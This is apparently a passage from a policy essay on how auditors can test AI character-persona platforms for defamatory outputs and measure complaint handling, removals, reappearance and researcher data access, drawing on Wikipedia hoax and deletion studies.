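The auditor should question each sampled persona as well as read its greeting, because the model writes everything after the greeting. The questions should be about crime, health, sex and money, and about other people. Some should contain a false premise, such as an affair that never happened.

The auditor also needs to ask more than once. If a persona accuses its subject's former manager of theft in one conversation out of 50, ten test conversations have an 18% chance of catching it, and a 95% chance would take about 150. At that rate, a million conversations that raised the subject would produce 20,000 accusations. It therefore makes sense to test popular personas hundreds of times, with software asking the questions and people checking a sample of the answers, and to test obscure ones less often.

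These tests shouldn't require anyone to read users' private chats. The platform can let the auditor's software question private personas too and report only the totals. The auditor should record which version of the model answered.

News can also affect which personas to test. In *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia*, Elebiary and Ciampaglia (2023) studied 83 hoaxes for which they had data on readers. The hoaxes were more likely than genuine articles created on the same day to follow a jump in views of related pages. If people behave similarly on persona platforms, an auditor should take an extra sample after a murder or a viral video, when users may be creating personas of the people involved.

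### Timing complaints and searching again

To test the complaint process, the auditor could recruit volunteers, create personas of them with their consent, and have each volunteer complain from an ordinary email address. The moderators shouldn't know which complaints are tests. Some tests should be unjustified complaints, such as one from someone claiming to be a senator's assistant and demanding the removal of harmless satire, because otherwise a platform that removes everything on request would get a perfect score. The auditor should keep the number of tests small so that they don't delay help for people like Clark.

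The auditor has to count the complaints that nobody answers. If a platform resolves 60 of 100 complaints within a day and ignores the other 40, the average time for resolved complaints is still under a day. Survival analysis, which Huq and Ciampaglia used for deletion nominations, includes the unanswered complaints by treating them as still waiting. The platform should also report how many chats each persona had between the complaint and the persona's removal, since a persona on the front page can do more harm in a day than an obscure one does in a month.

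Thirty days after each removal, the auditor should look for the persona again. The auditor should search as Clark's pupils would, using her nickname, subject and school, because the platform's own blocklist would mostly find what it already catches. The auditor should also check the creator's other personas. If a third of the removed personas are back after a month, the platform isn't doing well, even if it removed each one within an hour.

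Comparing how the platform treats women and men takes a fairly large number of complaints. Suppose it resolves 80% of men's complaints within two days but only 60% of women's. With 25 complaints from each group, that gap could easily be chance. With 100 from each, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the 20-point gap is probably real. Comparing famous and obscure people is harder because few famous people will volunteer for a test. The auditor would have to use the platform's records of their real complaints and account for their access to lawyers.

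To estimate how much legitimate material the rules remove, platforms should have a second reviewer judge a random sample of removed personas without knowing why they were removed. Counting successful appeals isn't enough, since many creators will never appeal.

A platform can also run an experiment that Wikipedia never did. When it introduces a new check, such as searching the web for a persona's picture, it can apply the check to a random half of new personas for a month and compare the two groups. Both groups should keep all existing protections, and moderators should still remove any violation they find in either. Because other changes during the month would affect both groups alike, the comparison would show what the new check added.

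### What outsiders can see

Wikipedia is unusually easy to study because anyone can download its page histories, deletion logs and discussions, along with hourly view counts for each page. Huq and Ciampaglia started from all 513,712 deletion discussions since 2001 and picked out the ones about people. They checked 500 of the biographies by hand and found that the data on the subject's sex, and on whether the subject was alive, were 98% accurate.

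An outsider who studies Character.AI can't see a persona's earlier versions or the complaints about it. If the persona disappears, the outsider can't tell whether a moderator or its creator removed it.

Even Wikipedia doesn't publish all its data. According to Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*, Kumar and colleagues could read deleted hoaxes only under a non-disclosure agreement, so they released just 64, all of which other websites had already copied. Elebiary and Ciampaglia later studied hoaxes without the private data and had to use a public list of 190. That list overrepresents hoaxes that lasted more than a month or got into the news, so it can't be used to measure how quickly editors catch ordinary ones.

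Social media companies have made outside research harder. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data in 2023. Reddit began charging heavy users of its data the same year and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many researchers relied on. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and offered approved researchers a more restricted replacement.

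Researchers can still get some data. Ma and colleagues were able to collect posts about Character.AI up to March 2025 through Reddit's own interface, but they took the top-ranking ones, which may leave out complaints that few people noticed. Lee and Joseph will share their Character.AI data with other academics on request, so a record of those greetings may survive even if the site shuts down.

A persona platform could give several independent research groups access to random samples of its personas and to its removal records, under agreements that protect the people depicted. With only one group, nobody else could check its work. The platform should also publish figures that anyone can compare over time, including how many personas it removed, how long complaints took and how many removed personas reappeared. It shouldn't publish the text of removed personas, because that would undo the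 removal for the people depicted.
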